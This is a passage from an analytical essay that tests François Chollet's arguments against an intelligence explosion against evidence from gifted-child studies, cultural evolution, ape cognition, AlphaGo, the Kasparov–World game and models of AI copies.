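Both children acquired a good deal of human behaviour despite starting late, so neither "effectively became an animal". The main thing they lacked was full language. Their cases suggest that a child who hears no language for the first ten or twelve years may never master it.

However, these cases can't show that isolation was the cause. Philippe Pinel, the leading French psychiatrist of the time, examined Victor and thought that he had been disabled from birth. If so, his parents may have abandoned him because he did not speak. When Genie was very young, a doctor suspected that she was developmentally delayed. She also suffered hunger, violence and terror, any of which can harm even a child who hears plenty of speech. Nobody tested either child before the isolation began, and there was no similar child to compare them with.

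In the 1940s, the sociologist Kingsley Davis described a third case, that of a girl he called Isabelle. She had spent her first six and a half years secluded in Ohio with her mother, who was deaf and did not speak. Isabelle could not speak when the authorities found her. Unlike Victor and Genie, she reached a normal level for her age, within about two years of intensive teaching. She was younger than they were when the teaching started, and she had had her mother's company. Her recovery fits the view that development needs other people, but it also shows that a child can make up several missing years quickly.

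Yudkowsky grants that children need human company to develop normally, and compares this to the way vision depends on light. The part of the brain that handles sight does not develop well in an animal that grows up in darkness. Evolution produced a visual system that relies on light because nearly all the animal's ancestors had it, not because light contains the instructions for seeing. If one child in ten had grown up in darkness, evolution might have produced a visual system that could develop without light, for example by having the eye send the brain simple made-up shapes. Human children have likewise nearly always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for minds that could develop without them. The failure of isolated children therefore shows that human brains rely on company, but not how much information the surroundings supply or whether engineers could supply it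 in some other way.

### Some experience and much experience

Yudkowsky's main reply to the development claim is that a mind can need some experience without needing so much that it develops slowly. He accepts as a mathematical truth that any general learner needs some data before it can solve a particular problem. But an AI that took three days to learn to use an octopus's body would meet this requirement, and he asks why the three days should matter.

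His example is the board game Go. Human players learn it from teachers, opponents and centuries of recorded games, and not even the most talented person could invent the whole art alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself. After three days it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee.

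In those three days, though, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. Chollet can fairly say that the program needed far more practice than people do, which makes it less intelligent by his 2019 definition. But the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much calendar time learning takes, and a machine can practise an enormous amount in a short time if the practice takes little computation.

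A machine can get feedback very easily in Go, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and the rules determine who has won. No simulator of comparable quality exists for chemistry or for running a company, so a machine has to wait for results from the world. AI research is in between. Its experiments run on computers and often give a clear score, but the large ones take weeks.

### The written record as an upbringing

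Chollet's essay appeared in 2017, before companies began to train very large language models on much of what people have written. Such a model has no body or childhood, but it does have a culture, because its training text contains the arguments, instructions, stories and computer code of millions of people.

In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker compared GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, with a child learning language. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language after three years. Pinker used this as evidence that the human capacity for language does not work like GPT-3. As with Go, the machine needed far more material than a person but far less time.

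Language models support part of the development claim. Without its training text, a model is a large set of random numbers, so its ability depends entirely on what civilisation supplies. But Chollet uses the claim to argue that nobody can raise intelligence by improving the brain alone, and the written record weakens that argument in two ways. First, developers who find a better design can train it on the text they already have, without waiting for a new culture to grow up around it. Second, they only have to train each model once. Every human child has to start from nothing, while a company can run thousands of copies of a trained model, each with everything the original learned.

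The body seems to matter less than Chollet expected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has never had a body, yet with the more generous of ARC Prize's two harnesses it solved most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the median person. A machine can apparently learn enough about objects, space and goals for such games from text, pictures and practice on computers. It may not be able to learn everything it needs for plumbing or surgery that way.

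Two doubts remain about text as a substitute for experience. The first is that people leave a lot out when they write. A published paper rarely lists the attempts that failed, and an experienced engineer may never have put into words the sense that a result looks wrong. AI research probably suffers less from this than most sciences, because so much of the work consists of code, logs and measurements, which are already on computers. The second doubt is whether a system that learns from human writing can surpass the writers. At least one system has surpassed the people it learned from. The original AlphaGo learned from human games and then, helped by practice against itself, beat the best human players. Its success again depended on a reliable way of telling a good move from a bad one without asking a person.

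### Einstein in the patent office

The opportunity claim concerns minds that have already developed. Chollet argues that if the brain decided success, people with exceptionally high IQs would live equally exceptional lives. They would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and take over the world, as some people fear an AI will. They don't, so he concludes that exceptional intelligence does not bring proportionally exceptional power. He thinks an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today.

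In an excerpt from the interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet added that many very smart people today are like Einstein when he was a patent clerk, because they are not working on any big scientific problem. He said Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he would otherwise have remained a clerk. Chollet calls intelligence the meeting of great problem-solving ability with a great problem. Without the problem, he says, there is only "potential intelligence" and an IQ is just a number.

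Einstein's biography supports Chollet's argument less well than Chollet suggests. Einstein published the special theory of relativity in 1905 while he was a clerk at the patent office in Bern, where he stayed until 1909. He needed an education in physics, access to journals and a real contradiction in the physics of his day, but he did not need to leave the patent office first. Crivello uses the same example against Chollet, pointing out that many physicists of the time had tenure, better libraries, brilliant colleagues and laboratories but did not make the discovery. Isaac Newton did some of his greatest work at his family's home in the countryside, where he had gone to escape the plague.

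Crivello has shown that something about the person made the difference among people with good enough circumstances, while Chollet argues that circumstances make the difference among people who are able enough. Both claims would be true if achievement is the product of ability and environment.

We can't judge from individual lives how much intelligence and circumstances each matter. Scott Aaronson answered Chollet's claim about people with very high IQs by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, whom we remember because they succeeded. Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely been enough to change history, and mentions William James Sidis, who entered Harvard at eleven and spent much of his adult life in minor office jobs. Sidis is also a selected case, remembered because he failed so conspicuously. To estimate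 how often great ability leads to great achievement, researchers have to choose people in childhood, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and follow them for decades.

### What became of gifted children

The psychologist Lewis Terman started the most famous study of this kind at Stanford University in 1921. According to *Terman Study of the Gifted* (2018), he selected 1,528 children with an average age of 11 and IQs of 135 or more, which put them in the top 1 per cent. Researchers were still following the survivors almost eighty years later, according to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman*. Many of the children went on to successful careers, but others became policemen, typists and filing clerks, and Terman concluded that intellect and achievement are far from perfectly correlated.

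Even if every winner of a Nobel Prize in science came from the top 1 per cent of ability, a group the size of Terman's would probably not contain one. If one person in a million wins, each member of the top 1 per cent has a chance of one in 10,000, and a group of 1,528 has only about a 14 per cent chance of containing a winner. Critics of intelligence testing point out that none of Terman's children won a Nobel Prize, while two boys who scored too low to get in did. Nautilus identifies them as the physicists William Shockley, who shared the prize in 1956, and Luis Alvarez, who won it in 1968. Their rejections show that one test on one day can miss people of very high ability.

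Terman's design has worse problems. The John Templeton Foundation's *Gifts That Keep on Giving* notes that he included few poor and almost no non-white children, and that he wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects. Both problems make it hard to separate the effects of ability and advantage. But both should also have made the group more successful, so the ordinary careers of many members are still evidence for Chollet's view.

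The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which began in 1971, has a better design for this question. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* describes it as a planned fifty-year study of more than 5,000 people in five groups. People in four of the groups took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, at about age twelve. The test is meant for students about to leave school, so it can distinguish between children who would all get full marks on a test for their own age.

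Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, reported on the most able group at about age 38. Its 320 members had scored at least 700 in the mathematics part or 630 in the verbal part before they turned 13, which put them in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age. The researchers combined surveys with internet searches for patents, publications and jobs, so they may have missed some achievements. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016), in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, checked the result with 259 equally gifted people from a separate Duke University programme.

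| By about age 40 | US population | SMPY, top 1 in 10,000 | Duke, top 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | about 2% | 44% | 37% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | far below 2% | 7.5% | 4.3% |
| At least one patent | about 1% | 15% | 9% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | under 1% in science and technology | 24% | 39% |

A doctorate was thus about 22 times as common in the SMPY group as in the population, and nearly twice as common as in the top 1 per cent as a whole, where the share is 23 per cent. *Top 1 in 10,000*, an earlier follow-up by Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), had put the rate at more than 50 times the normal one, but that figure covered degrees the participants were still pursuing in their early twenties.

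The numbers support some of Chollet's statements better than others. The members of the group did not take over the world, more than half have no doctorate, and about 85 per cent have no patent. Among the 225 who reported their income at about age 33, the median was $80,000, a good professional salary at the time. One in 10,000 of the world's population is about 800,000 people, and far fewer than that have done work comparable to Einstein's, so ability of this kind is clearly not enough for historic achievement.

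The evidence counts against the bottleneck claim, however. Test scores at the age of twelve predict patents 25 years later, even among gifted people, which would not happen if the environment held everyone back and extra ability made no difference. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 SMPY participants from the top 1 per cent, divided into four equal groups by their early SAT scores. More than 25 years later, the highest quarter were much more likely than the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication or an income in the top 5 per cent. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) likewise rejects the claim that ability stops mattering above some threshold, but adds that interests and lifestyle preferences matter too.

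A defender of Chollet can reply that high scores bring better opportunities. A child who does brilliantly on the SAT may get a place at a better university, and that university may explain their later success. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested part of this reply with 1,586 people from the top 1 per cent. Among people with the same level of degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, those with higher mathematics scores at the age of twelve were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. According to Lubinski and Benbow, the pattern remains after controlling for the quality of the university. Talented people also attract better supervisors and more money, so their environment may still contribute, but the results make a purely environmental explanation much less likely.

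SMPY also casts doubt on the idea that geniuses find their problems mostly by luck. Kell and colleagues found that people whose verbal scores were stronger than their mathematics scores tended to go into the humanities, and people with the opposite pattern into science and technology. To some extent, then, people look for problems that suit them.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) gives little evidence about how able people fare in bad circumstances, because nearly all its participants grew up in rich countries with schools, libraries and someone who signed them up for the exam. Critics quoted in Nature (2016) say that talent searches miss many bright children in poor and rural districts. Kell and colleagues reject the idea that very able children will do well in any educational system, and write that ability, motivation and opportunity are all necessary. Opportunity matters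 a great deal, but among people in decent surroundings, the more able still achieve more. The evidence therefore fits a model in which achievement is the product of ability and opportunity better than one in which the lower of the two sets the limit.

Chollet's word "proportionally" is also a problem, because an IQ score expresses a person's rank in the population. An IQ of 160 does not mean 1.6 times the intelligence of someone with 100, so nobody can say what a proportional achievement would be. The gaps between people near the top may be large even when their ranks are close. Kell and colleagues cite Francis Galton's study of nineteenth-century Cambridge mathematics students, who sat 44 hours of exams over eight days. The examiners tried to award marks in equal units of knowledge, and the best student tended to score more than twice as high as the second. Output in SMPY was just as uneven.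 Seven of the 31 people who reported research grants had received more than three quarters of the money, and one of the 21 people who produced music accounted for 500 of the 872 productions. Small differences in ability, large differences in drive, and luck could all produce this pattern.

### The narrow range of human minds

Even a perfect study of gifted people would cover only human brains, which Yudkowsky thinks are too similar to show what a machine could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times as large as other people's, nor did it run 10,000 times as fast. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same model, with the same engine but slightly different sizes and different ornaments.

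He supports this with an argument from genetics. Suppose a new mental faculty needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, and that person's children would usually lose some of them. Natural selection can hardly favour a combination that occurs so rarely. It has to build complex machinery gradually, from parts that nearly everyone already has. So a genius cannot have a whole faculty that other people lack, and the differences between people come from small variations in the faculties they share.

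If that is right, studies of gifted people measure the effect of small improvements to a standard design. Such studies are weak evidence about the effect of large improvements, as the following table shows. It gives achievement under three simple rules as mental capacity *c* increases from 1, the average person's level. All three rules have the same value and slope at *c* = 1.

| Mental capacity *c* | Achievement levels off: 2 − 1/*c* | Achievement is proportional: *c* | Achievement accelerates: (1 + *c*²)/2 |
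|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

If all human capacities lay between 1 and 1.2, researchers would have to distinguish a predicted achievement of 1.17 from one of 1.22 to know which rule is right. They couldn't do so with achievements as uneven as those in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY). At a capacity of 1,000, the two rules' predictions differ by a factor of 250,000.

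Human achievement cannot establish what a machine with far greater capacity could do. Chollet cannot argue that such a machine could not take over the world because John von Neumann did not. Yudkowsky points out that von Neumann's life would have looked the same even if a brain a hundred times larger and a million times faster could do extraordinary things. Nor can anyone extrapolate to a machine from the advantage of the top quarter of SMPY over the bottom quarter. The human data are weak evidence against Kevin Kelly's suspicion that people might already be close to the level where more intelligence stops being useful. If they were, the benefit should fade among the highest scorers, and it does not. The top 1 per cent is a useful group in which to look for this because, according to Lubinski and Benbow, it contains more than a third of the whole range of ability.

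IQ is also a poor guide outside the human range. People who score high on an IQ test are usually good at many other things. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that machines need not follow this pattern, so a machine's high IQ score does not justify assumptions about what else it can do. Boaz Barak wrote in 2017 that an algorithm had already outperformed most people on IQ tests. It plainly had none of the other abilities that such a score would suggest in a person. We therefore can't use the careers of people with an IQ of 160 to predict what a machine with the same score will achieve, good or bad.

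Machines can differ from each other far more than people do. Crivello quotes a calculation that the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol used about a megawatt of power, as much as 50,000 human brains at 20 watts each. Some people called the match unfair for this reason, but Crivello thinks it shows the advantage of machines, because developers who find a method that works can run it on more hardware. Speed can vary even more. A mind that ran a thousand times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and one that ran a million times as fast, the figure Yudkowsky uses, would do it in 32 seconds.

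Copying matters most for the argument about Einstein. A very talented person may never meet the right problem, and nobody can make a second one and try again. A company that owns a capable AI system can run many copies and give each a different problem. It can also choose the problems, and AI companies have an obvious reason to choose AI research. The copies therefore do not need luck to get the match between talent and problem that Chollet describes.

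Barak expects that even a simulated population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. Chollet's observation about people with very high IQs doesn't answer this, because the gain would come from numbers and speed. His argument is stronger for opportunities that can't be copied with the software. A thousand copies of a physicist would still have to share the same particle accelerator, and a thousand copies of an AI researcher would have to share the company's computers.

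## Whether civilisation, not the single mind, does the work

If intelligence depends on its surroundings, it matters what the surroundings consist of. Chollet's answer is mostly other people, living and dead. In passages that MIRI quotes, he describes civilisation as a system of billions of brains that has accumulated knowledge over thousands of years. He thinks this system now contains far more externalised intelligence, in books, computers, mathematics and the internet, than biological intelligence. His argument runs:

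1. Most human problem-solving ability is externalised, and only a little of it lies in any one brain.
2. This ability grew because culture accumulated, while brains hardly changed.
3. Designing AI is work of this kind. Civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and no individual could.
4. A machine with a better brain would be one better part in a very large system.
5. So better artificial brains will not change the pace of progress in any qualitative way, and no AI will design a greater AI by itself, any more than a person can.

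The inference from 2 to 5 relies on a history in which brains hardly changed, so it has the same weakness as the example of the gifted person 10,000 years ago. The first two premises are much stronger, and most of the evidence for them comes from anthropology.

### The collective brain

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the planet because they learn from each other, and that individual cleverness has little to do with it. He calls a population that shares and recombines ideas a collective brain. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an innovation no more needs a specific innovator than a thought needs a specific neuron. Most people understand the things they use much less well than they believe. Solutions can still accumulate because people copy what works, and large advances usually come from luck and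 combining existing ideas.

Henrich's best-known evidence is the fate of European explorers. In 1845 John Franklin took two ships and about 130 men into the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped them near King William Island, and they all died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, and the explorers began preparing it themselves. They ate plenty of it but still wasted away. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The local methods of preparation reduce the harm, and people could use them without knowing about the enzyme, but the explorers did not follow them in full. Burke and Wills died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

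These men were capable adults with every reason to think hard, so the cases support the first premise well. The explorers' deaths show that an ordinary brain cannot replace centuries of trial and error within a few months. They are less informative about how quickly a much better brain could get through that trial and error, because starving men have little opportunity to experiment. Local hunters could also hardly have fed a hundred sailors who arrived at once, whatever the sailors knew.

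### The loss of tools in Tasmania

If culture is held by a population, a small population should have trouble keeping it. Henrich made this argument about Tasmania in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The older layers of Tasmanian sites contain bone tools and fish remains, but both disappear by about 3,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than people on the mainland.

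Henrich explains this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies usually fall short of the original by an amount α, but they vary, with a spread β, and occasionally someone does better than the person they learned from. With N learners, and on Henrich's assumption about the shape of the spread, the skill of the best person changes in each generation by

−α + β·(ln N + 0.577)

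The first term is the skill lost in copying, and the second is the skill gained by the luckiest learner. A skill survives only if N is large enough for the gain to cover the loss. If α is eight times β, about 1,700 learners are enough. A slightly harder skill, with α nine times β, needs about 4,600. An island with 4,000 learners would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second, even if its people were as intelligent as anyone else.

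Other researchers dispute both the facts and the explanation. Mainlanders may have invented some of their tools after the separation, in which case the Tasmanians never lost them. Giving up fish may have been sensible where seals and shellfish were plentiful. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the risks of their environment and how much they move around, not population size, explain the differences between hunter-gatherers' toolkits. Krist Vaesen and colleagues made a similar case in 2016 about the archaeological record more generally. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten societies in Oceania and found that the larger societies had more kinds of fishing tools, and that their tools were more complex.

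Tasmania is therefore doubtful evidence for the effect of population size. Chollet's first premise does not depend on the Tasmanian case, since the explorers' cases and everyone's dependence on schooling support it without any claim about population size.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Humans differ from chimpanzees in both their brains and their culture, so comparing the species can help show which difference explains human abilities. Human brains are about three times as large as those of the great apes. If a larger brain makes an animal better at everything, even small children should outperform apes on every kind of task. If the main human advantage is learning from others, children should at first be ahead only in social tasks.

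In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions by giving 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could not yet read and had not been to school. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as containers moved, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following a person's gaze or working out what someone was trying to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

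| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The averages for physical tasks were equal, but results on some individual tasks differed. Chimpanzees did better than children at adding quantities and using the stick, while children did better at three tasks that required judging causes before acting. None of these differences was comparable to the gap in the social tasks, where children scored about twice as high as either species of ape. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have special skills for learning what their group knows, and that most later human abilities develop from these skills.

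*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) disputes the social half of the result, objecting that studies of this kind compare children from ordinary families with apes from institutions, who have had much less practice with human gestures. The apes and children in Herrmann's study also differed in age, recruitment and test setting. In an earlier experiment on pointing, the only two apes raised in a human cultural environment performed about as well as the children. Two apes are a tiny sample, but if upbringing explains part of the gap, that further supports Chollet's view that minds depend on their surroundings.

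The physical half of the tests may not detect what a larger brain contributes. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than those of chimpanzees, got results largely comparable to those of apes on the same tests. Brain size may instead matter little for physical reasoning, but if the tests do miss its contribution, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence against an advantage in general intelligence. The children were also only two and a half, an age at which human brains are still developing.

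Even if the original conclusion is right, it supports Chollet's argument less than it first appears to, because the special skill for learning from others belongs to individual brains. Chimpanzees have some culture too. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a case in which the exploratory actions of different chimpanzees combined into a new technology, which others in the group then learned by watching. But chimpanzee culture does not keep building on itself to anything like the human extent, and on Herrmann's account this is because of a difference in what each individual can learn.

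### Three explanations of the gap

Yudkowsky again compares humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee is one part of an ecology, yet humans, with better brains, built an economy that grew far beyond the supply of chimpanzee food. He takes this gap as evidence that better brains bring large returns.

His more detailed argument concerns the growth of the human brain over the last few million years. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours a larger brain only when the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it uses. Because brains kept growing, Yudkowsky infers in his MIRI reply that the marginal returns to brain size increased over time, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving. He adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that if each gain were much harder than the last, one might expect the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* to have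 taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified.

The inference is valid but easy to overstate. Suppose that a brain of size *s* brings a benefit of q·ln s, where *q* measures how much use the animal can make of brain tissue, and that each unit of tissue requires one unit of food. An extra unit then brings a benefit of q/s, so growth brings a net benefit until *s* equals *q*. If *q* triples over two million years, brain size triples as well, yet the returns to size alone are diminishing at every moment. The fossil record therefore shows that something kept raising *q*, not that making a mind larger without changing its design brings accelerating gains.

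Culture could have driven the evolution of large brains, since an animal with more to learn from its neighbours has more use for a large brain. In the computer simulation of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, accurate social learning drives the evolution of larger brains. If the simulated population already learns socially, culture begins to accumulate under a wide range of conditions once copying is more than about 85 per cent accurate. If the population starts with animals that learn alone, accuracy has to be close to 100 per cent, although this figure may be too high because the simulation's assumptions are unfavourable to social learning. On this account, brains and culture caused each other to grow, so it makes little sense to credit one over the other.

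The economist Robin Hanson put more weight on culture when he debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, in 2008. He thought that people pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass innovations on, and that progress since then has come from many small innovations across the economy. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years among foragers, every thousand years or so among farmers and every fifteen years in the industrial age. Brains had little to do with the accelerations that came with farming and industry. Hanson expected AI to grow the same way, with many firms improving many tools and trading with each other, and doubted that one project would find an insight that put it far ahead of everyone else.

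This sounds like Chollet's argument, but Hanson did not expect growth to remain slow. In work from 1998 that Yudkowsky cites, Hanson predicted that the world economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether growth would be concentrated in one place. Someone can believe that progress comes from civilisation rather than single minds and still expect it to speed up enormously.

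Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a third explanation in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so they were much worse at these things than animals with similar brains could have been. Once evolution began to favour these abilities, modest changes produced a huge improvement. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so they should find the intermediate steps and sell them. Christiano therefore concluded that the gap between chimpanzees and humans is poor evidence for a sudden jump in AI. He too expected growth to become very fast, but only after years of visible effects.

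Christiano's point weakens the analogy more than it weakens the case for an explosion. Developers select for what they can measure, and a company can test only indirectly how much a system would contribute to years of research. An ability nobody is measuring could still improve abruptly. But since 2018 companies have made AI research itself a target, and Christiano expects gradual progress on abilities that developers target.

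All three explanations count against step 4 of Chollet's argument, because in the one case we know of, a change in the individual parts did transform the whole system. A defender of Chollet can answer that humans have already crossed a single threshold, from culture that hardly accumulates to culture that does, so a cleverer participant would only speed up a process already under way. This seems to me the best form of the civilisation argument, and the evidence about apes cannot refute it.

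It does leave open whether machines could cross a further threshold of their own, for example by passing on everything they have learned.

### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky also replies that a single mind can outperform a civilisation. He states the premise that Chollet seems to need, which is that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a civilisation that has put a lot of effort into it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is only a partial counterexample, because engineers built it with the tools of their civilisation and it did not build anything itself.

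The human example in the MIRI reply is a game that Kasparov played over the internet in 1999 against anyone who wanted to vote on the moves. Kasparov won, although his opponents together had thousands of times as much brain matter, and according to the reply this suggests that people combine their abilities very inefficiently. Speech is slow, so a thousand people who communicate by speech achieve far less than a thousand times what one person can.

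The details are less favourable to this reading, because the match was closer to a contest between two small teams than to one brain against thousands. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, report that the game lasted from 21 June to 22 October, with the two sides moving on alternate days, and that about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. But 90 to 95 per cent of the voters saw only the moves recommended by four official coaches, aged 14 to 19. The serious analysis came from the coaches, some outside experts and a core of 10 to 20 regulars on the game's public bulletin board. Kasparov consulted two other grandmasters and a chess program, and he read his opponents' discussions on the board.

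The World lost on a move that some of its best advisers had recommended. Voters accepted the recommendation of Irina Krush, the 15-year-old coach who coordinated the analysis, on every move from the 10th to the 50th. They overruled her on moves 51 and 52, and Marko and Haworth thought at the time that move 52 was probably the crucial weakening. Later computer analysis of all such endgames showed that the position was still a draw. The losing move was the 54th, a pawn advance that Krush and others on the board had recommended, while another coach suggested a queen move that would have held the draw. An email failure kept Krush's advice from voters on move 58, but the game was already lost by then.

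Michael Nielsen draws the opposite lesson from the same game in *Kasparov versus the World*. None of the World's players was as strong as Kasparov, yet together they played far better than any of them could have alone. Kasparov said he had put more energy into this game than any other. Nielsen gives much of the credit to a public tree of moves and replies that Krush maintained, so that nobody wasted time on lines others had refuted. An earlier crowd without such coordination had lost easily to another former champion, Anatoly Karpov. One reader objected that having a day for each move removes much of a champion's advantage, since everyone can consult books and move the pieces around.

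One game cannot settle how well groups think, but the comparison with Karpov's game suggests that organisation matters more than numbers. That supports Chollet's claim that external tools are part of intelligence. It also suggests that a group of machines might gain a lot if its members could share their work faster and more completely than people can.

### A civilisation of copies

Chollet treats AI as one new participant among billions, but companies can copy their systems and already run many agents at once. Yudkowsky deliberately writes of smarter "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups, and in the MIRI reply he says it matters little whether one agent or a hundred produce the result. If progress comes from civilisation rather than single minds, a population of machines could produce it too. Good's argument then needs only a small change: a society of machines designs better machines,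 which form a better society.

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* says that innovation depends on how much people interact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how varied their ideas and practices are. Copies of an AI system should do very well on the first two. They can exchange long documents in seconds, and copying a model loses nothing it has learned. Variety is harder for them, because they have the same training and the same blind spots.

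In Henrich's equation, exact copying makes α zero, so even a tiny population loses nothing, but it also makes β zero, so the best member never improves. If the copies vary enough to make β positive while α stays at zero, going from a thousand copies to a million raises ln N + 0.577 from 7.5 to 14.4, so progress in each round less than doubles. The model describes lucky variation, not planned research, and machines could complete a round much faster than a human generation. Still, it gives no reason to expect progress in proportion to the number of copies.

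Shared blind spots also limit what copies gain by pooling their judgements. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, with 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Averaging the estimates of *n* equally accurate copies is then as good as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ) independent estimates.

| Correlation ρ | 100 copies are worth | 1,000,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
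| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

If the errors of a million copies have a correlation of one half, the copies together judge about as well as two independent experts. Human experts share errors too, since they read the same textbooks, but they differ in upbringing, training and interests.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems from different companies think alike. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave many language models open-ended requests and found that each model repeated itself and that different models gave strikingly similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors described time as a river or a weaver. Using several companies' models may therefore add less diversity than one would hope.

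But a large population can do more than pool opinions. Copies can also divide up a job, and a thousand programmers fixing a thousand different faults do not need to disagree with each other. Copies can also make many attempts at one problem, if something can recognise a success. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) gave an AI model a set of real software faults to repair. The model repaired 15.9 per cent of them when it had one attempt at each, and 56 per cent when it had 250 attempts at each and one success was enough. Randomness alone therefore varied the model's answers enough for it to solve more than three times as many problems.

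The model never repaired the remaining 44 per cent of faults, even with 250 attempts at each. If every attempt at every fault had had an independent 15.9 per cent chance of success, that many attempts would have repaired practically all of them. The 56 per cent success rate also depends on having tests that identify a correct repair. Brown and colleagues found that, without such tests, methods for choosing the best answer stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

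A society of copies should therefore be strongest at research whose results a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and weakest at research that requires judging which unfamiliar idea deserves years of work. AI research includes both kinds. Developers can deliberately create some variety by training copies on different material or letting them specialise and learn from different experiments, but each measure sacrifices some of the low cost and easy sharing that make copies attractive.

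## Whether the lack of precedent shows that no mind can design a better one

Chollet's next argument depends less on any theory of intelligence and more on history. In passages that Mind Matters and MIRI quote, it runs like this:

1. Billions of human brains have come and gone.
2. None of them, on its own, designed an intelligence greater than itself.
3. If a single brain could do this in one lifetime, some brain would have done it by now.
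4. So a single human brain cannot do it.
5. A superhuman AI would be in the same position, and could no more design something greater than itself than we can.
6. Only civilisation as a whole can produce superhuman AI, over a very long time.

Only the first two steps of the argument are observations, although Chollet calls the claim purely empirical. In step 3 he infers that nobody can design a better mind from the fact that nobody has, and in step 5 he extends that conclusion from people to machines that do not exist yet.

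### What counts as a trial

The rule of succession, which Yudkowsky used to predict coin flips, gives a rough estimate of the chance of success after a run of failures. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). Chollet counts everyone who has lived as a trial. If *n* is ten billion, a low estimate of how many people have lived, the next person's chance is about one in ten billion. But hardly any of those people tried to design an intelligence, and nobody before the 1940s had an electronic computer. If only people who worked on AI with computers count, and there were 3,000 of them, the chance is one in 3,002, over three million times as high.

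The rule also gives the first trial a one-half chance of success. Tom Davidson considers this its main defect in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He lets the user choose a more sensible starting value. In the simplest version, if the first trial has a 1/X chance of success, the next trial after *n* failures has a chance of 1/(n + X).

| Who counts as having tried | Failures | Next trial, starting from 1 in 2 | Next trial, starting from 1 in a million |
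|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who has lived | 10 billion | 1 in 10,000,000,002 | 1 in 10,001,000,000 |
| AI researchers with computers | 3,000 | 1 in 3,002 | 1 in 1,003,000 |
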